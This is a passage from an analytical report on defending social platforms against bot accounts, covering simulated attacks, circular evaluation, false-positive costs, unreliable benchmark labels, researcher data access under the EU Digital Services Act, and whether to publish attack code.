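Most of the changes an attacker could make to an account are useless to them. Biggio and colleagues' model of the attacker rules out changes that would stop the attack from working, so an account that exists to advertise a shop still has to mention the shop. The model also includes the fact that some signals depend on each other. For example, an operator can't raise an account's total posts this week without raising its average posts per day.

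A platform can also prepare for several tactics with one defence. If the same $100,000 pays for a defence against three tactics, each with a 10% chance of being used, the defence saves $150,000 on average. Looking for coordination between accounts may be such a defence, since it can work whatever the accounts write.

Cresci suggested covering more possibilities with a generative adversarial network, in which two programs train against each other. The generator produces artificial malicious accounts, and the discriminator learns to tell malicious accounts, real or artificial, from legitimate ones. Each improves in response to the other, so the system could produce many plausible examples without anyone designing each one. But Cresci listed how to judge whether artificial accounts are realistic and representative of future malicious accounts as an open problem. A generator that learns to resemble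 recorded bots may never produce anything like the move to image spam.

Reactive defenders largely avoid this obstacle because they start from a tactic that attackers have found worthwhile. They may still guess wrongly about the next variation when they design a repair.

### Circular tests

The same researchers often write both the simulated attack and the detector, so both reflect the same beliefs about attackers. If the researchers believe that bots post at regular hours, they may simulate bots that do so and build a detector that looks for regular posting. The detector will score well on the simulated bots, but that score is not evidence that it would detect real ones.

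The GenBot experiment was circular in the opposite direction because its bots had evolved to match people on the digital DNA detector's own measure of similarity. Three of the four researchers who wrote *Better Safe Than Sorry* had helped to develop that detector.

A partial remedy is to test a detector against attacks of increasing strength and plot the results as a security evaluation curve. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with two hypothetical classifiers, one of which is more accurate when nobody attacks but loses accuracy faster as attacks get stronger. The table shows invented figures for two such detectors, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%.

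| Signals the attacker changes | Detector A: recall | Detector B: recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 88% |
| 1 | 80% | 85% |
| 2 | 45% | 78% |
| 3 | 15% | 66% |

An ordinary test covers only the first row, where A does better. With the full curves, a platform can choose between A and B based on the attackers it expects. If some attackers change nothing and the rest change two signals, B catches more accounts than A when the second group makes up more than 17.5% of the total.

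A curve also makes it harder for researchers to report only the attack strength that makes their work look best. But they still choose the kind of attack, and a badly chosen one produces a flat curve that makes the detector look robust, as Šrndić and Laskov's first attack on their PDF detector did. Researchers can check for this by extending the curve until the attacker can change everything. The attacker can then copy a legitimate account exactly, so recall should fall to the false positive rate, here 1%. If it stays higher, the simulated attack is weaker than it could be.

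Changing two signals might cost an attacker a few cents or several hundred dollars, so a curve that shows the attacker's spending would be more useful than one that shows the number of signals changed, if anyone can estimate the costs.

A better remedy is to have people other than the detector's designers write the attack. Biggio and Roli distinguish attackers by how much they know. Testing against an attacker who knows everything about the detector gives an upper limit on the damage. An attacker with limited knowledge collects similar data, trains a substitute detector, develops an attack against it and then tries that attack on the real detector. A second team could play the attacker with limited knowledge, without seeing the first team's design.

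Circular tests are less of a problem for reactive detection because real attackers supply the test cases. But the way accounts are labelled can still make a test circular. For example, Cresci and colleagues identified social spambots by their similarity and then found that methods based on similarity detected them best.

### A wider net

A detector that covers attacks nobody has seen yet will usually flag more legitimate accounts. On a large platform, even a small change in the false positive rate affects many people. If a platform has 1 billion accounts and 5% are malicious, a detector with 90% recall catches 45 million of the 50 million malicious accounts, and its false positive rate applies to the other 950 million, which are legitimate.

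| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts flagged | 45 million | 45 million |
| Legitimate accounts flagged | 9.5 million | 28.5 million |
| All accounts flagged | 54.5 million | 73.5 million |
| Precision | 83% | 61% |

With the wide detector, 19 million more legitimate users lose their accounts, at least temporarily. Whether that is justified depends on how many more malicious accounts it catches later. If operators move 10 million accounts to a new tactic, and the narrow detector catches 30% of them while the wide one catches 90%, the wide one removes 6 million more malicious accounts. It still flags about three extra legitimate users for each extra malicious account. If the new tactic never appears, flagging those users brings no benefit.

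Precision also depends on how common malicious accounts are. If earlier defences have reduced them to 1% of all accounts, precision is 48% with a false positive rate of 1%, and 23% with a rate of 3%.

A platform could ask flagged users to pass a check instead of removing their accounts. If 95% of the 28.5 million legitimate users pass, about 1.4 million will still lose access. At a minute each, the checks would also take the legitimate users about 54 years in total.

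A platform could also train the wider detector in advance and run it on live accounts to measure its false positives, but act on the results only at the first sign of the attack. The platform could no longer expect to stop an attack on the first day, but it wouldn't have to label accounts or train a model while the attack is under way.

Reactive defenders face the same problem, and often have less time to test a new detector before they use it. But they broaden detection only to catch attacks that are already happening.

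### Few reliable labels

A proactive defender needs trustworthy examples of malicious and legitimate accounts, both to build a simulation and to test its output. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) examined 28 datasets of Twitter accounts and found that most represented bots in general poorly. At least 58 published papers had relied on one or more of these datasets.

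One of the most popular datasets comes from Cresci and colleagues' 2017 study of social spambots. The best published model, a deep neural network, separated its bots from its humans almost perfectly. Hays and colleagues nearly matched that by asking a single yes/no question about each account, which classified 98% of them correctly. A second question worked equally well. On the 2011 dataset that Lee, Eoff and Caverlee gathered with decoys, a few questions classified 91% of accounts correctly.

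A model can score almost perfectly on a bot-detection dataset by learning how the data was collected, but bots are not that easy to recognise in practice. In one dataset, one of the two questions used to separate bots from humans worked because researchers had originally collected the human accounts for a project on tracking natural disasters through Twitter, and all of these people had tweeted the word "earthquake".

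Combining datasets didn't solve the problem. When Hays and colleagues trained models on all the datasets but one, the models did poorly on the one left out. Simple rules could also identify which dataset a bot of a given type had come from, so even bots of the same type differed depending on who had collected them.

The labels are also doubtful. In most of the datasets, people labelled the accounts by eye, and people are bad at identifying newer bots. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are also biased towards suspecting accounts whose opinions they don't share. When software and a person run an account together, neither "bot" nor "human" may be the right label.

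Simulation seems to help, because researchers know for certain which accounts they made up. *Better Safe Than Sorry* suggests that varying GenBot's settings could supply large amounts of fresh training data. But researchers still need data from legitimate accounts. GenBot imitated human accounts from the same 2017 collection, whose owners had tweeted about an earthquake and then answered a stranger's question. Such people may well reply to others more often than most users do.

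Simulated bots can also have telltale traits that real bots lack. GenBot's bots had unusually high entropy, so a single check of entropy might separate many of them from humans. A detector trained on these bots could learn to rely on that trait and fail to detect real ones.

Researchers can also test for this problem easily with Hays and colleagues' method, by training a very simple model alongside the complex one. If the simple model does nearly as well, and the complex one fails on other datasets, the patterns in the data probably come from how the data were collected or simulated.

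Reactive detection needs labels at least as much, because it needs new ones for every new attack. Biggio and colleagues also point out that when a detector learns from data collected during use, attackers can tamper with what it learns. Reactive detection has this problem, which simulation in a laboratory avoids.

### Researchers' access to data

Academics used to collect these datasets from Twitter for free, but Twitter, now X, withdrew free access for academic researchers in 2023, according to Boutopoulou (2026) in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. The following year, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying posts on its platforms. Access to X's data beyond the basic tiers now costs at least $5,000 a month, according to Marsh and Seiling (2026) in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. This helps explain why studies published in 2026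 still tested detectors on Twitter accounts from 2023 or earlier.

The main legal remedy is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act. It requires very large platforms, which reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month, to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks" such as threats to elections. It gives researchers two routes to the data.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
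|---|---|---|
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who handles the application | The platform | A national regulator |
| Must the researcher belong to an institution? | No | Yes |
| Position in 2026 | X has until January 2027 to improve access | No application approved by mid-September |

Researchers' access to public platform data has improved, but only under pressure. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for restricting this access. Marsh and Seiling report from the Commission's decision that X had three part-time employees assessing applications, and that it approved none in the first five months after the rule requiring access took effect and only 4.7% in May 2024.

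EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that in July the Commission accepted X's plan to put this right. X will give eligible researchers free access and stop using its terms of service to forbid them from collecting public data with their own software. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient because it found weaknesses in how X proposed to audit the changes.

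Public data show what an account posts, but not which device it uses or what the platform already suspects about it. To get that information, researchers need vetted access under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has barely begun to work. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 applications by 19 May. Regulators had still approved none four months later, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller.

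Some of the delay is due to regulators' caution, as they often put several rounds of questions to applicants. Most applications also go to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered. Researchers have to apply separately for each platform, which makes it harder to study campaigns that operate on several. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) published an account of their rejected application, *If at first you don’t succeed*, to help others avoid the same mistakes.

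The law's reach is growing. The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to its list in August (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Britain is further behind. A taskforce there spent a year gathering evidence and concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

Platforms already have the data they need to build proactive defences, and they sometimes publish the results, as Facebook did in its DEC paper. But outsiders can't check those results, and Hays and colleagues warn that platforms may have reasons to misrepresent how common bots are. Outsiders can follow moderation decisions almost in real time through a public database described by the European Commission (2025), but it doesn't contain the account histories that a simulation would need.

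Lost access hurts reactive research just as badly. Few academics could now afford the kind of search through Twitter posts that uncovered fox8.

### Whether to publish simulated attacks

A simulation good enough to prepare defenders might also help attackers. The GenBot researchers put their code and data online for scientific use. In its ethics section, *Better Safe Than Sorry* responds to the objection that this helps people who run botnets. It says that the bots were built to improve detection and were not meant for those people, that earlier research that involved building bots is open to the same criticism, and that some bots are useful. The section doesn't assess what an attacker could do with the code.

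There is a good case for open release. Other researchers can find errors, and small platforms that can't afford their own simulations can use the results. Attackers may also gain little, because they already have plenty of material. Cresci cites studies that found more than 4,000 public repositories of Twitter bot code in 2016 and more than 40,000 repositories of bot code by 2018. Biggio and colleagues argue that designers should assume as little as possible about what they can keep secret, which suggests that a detector shouldn't depend on research staying unpublished.

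Researchers who find a weakness in a detector could follow the custom in software security, which is to tell the company privately and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. This would give platforms time to respond before the weakness became public. But a detector's weakness may have no quick repair, whereas a software company can usually fix a flaw completely with an update. If the platform does nothing, the delay only keeps other defenders uninformed.

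Under restricted release, researchers publish their findings but share the code and simulated accounts only with platforms and approved researchers. This keeps the most usable parts away from casual attackers. But someone has to approve the recipients, and the slow start of Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act shows how long that can take. Independent checks would also become rarer, a serious drawback in a field where so many tests are circular.

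Whether to publish the code probably depends on how much work remains for an attacker. GenBot produces only sequences of actions. An operator would still need accounts, content and a way to carry out the actions, so publishing its code was a small risk. A program that writes convincing posts and learns to avoid a working detector would be much closer to a finished tool, so the case for publishing the results but restricting the code is stronger.

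Researchers who work on reactive detection also face a dilemma over publication. When Yang and Menczer explained that ChatGPT's refusals had exposed the fox8 botnet, they helped other researchers look for similar networks, but also showed operators which messages to remove.

### Counting attacks that never happened

A team that prevents attacks has much less to show for its work than a team that can count the malicious accounts it has removed. If a tactic never appears, the preparation may have deterred attackers, or nobody may have intended to use the tactic.

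Successful prevention can make a platform's figures look worse. For example, if operators create 10 million fake accounts a month and the platform removes 90% of them, 1 million remain. If a new sign-up check then stops 6 million from being created, and the platform still removes 90% of the rest, removals fall from 9 million to 3.6 million and only 400,000 fake accounts remain. Users are better off, but a manager who judges the team by its removals sees a 60% fall. Meta's published count of fake accounts has this bias because it leaves out blocked sign-ups.

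Prevention is hard to fund because its costs are certain and appear in this year's budget, while its benefits are invisible if all goes well. Managers may spend too little on it even when it would pay for itself, or keep paying for useless preparation because a year with few attacks looks like success.

A platform can measure part of the benefit of a prepared detector by running the old one in the background. If the prepared detector catches 10,000 accounts in a new campaign and the old one would have caught 7,000, the other 3,000 catches are due to the preparation. The platform can also withhold a defence from a small group of accounts, as Facebook did with its verification checks, and compare them with the rest. Neither method counts the operators who gave up or went elsewhere. The market price of accounts can give a rough indication of how many did, because a defence that makes working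 accounts scarce should make them more expensive.

Defenders could also record their forecasts, such as a 20% chance that a certain tactic will appear within a year. If about a fifth of the tactics a team rates at 20% appear in that time, managers have some reason to trust its judgement about what to prepare for. But a defence that deters attackers will make a correct forecast look wrong, so it would help to check whether the tactic appeared on platforms that had not prepared for it.

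Reactive defenders have a milder version of this problem. They can count the accounts they remove, but they can't measure the harm the removals prevented.
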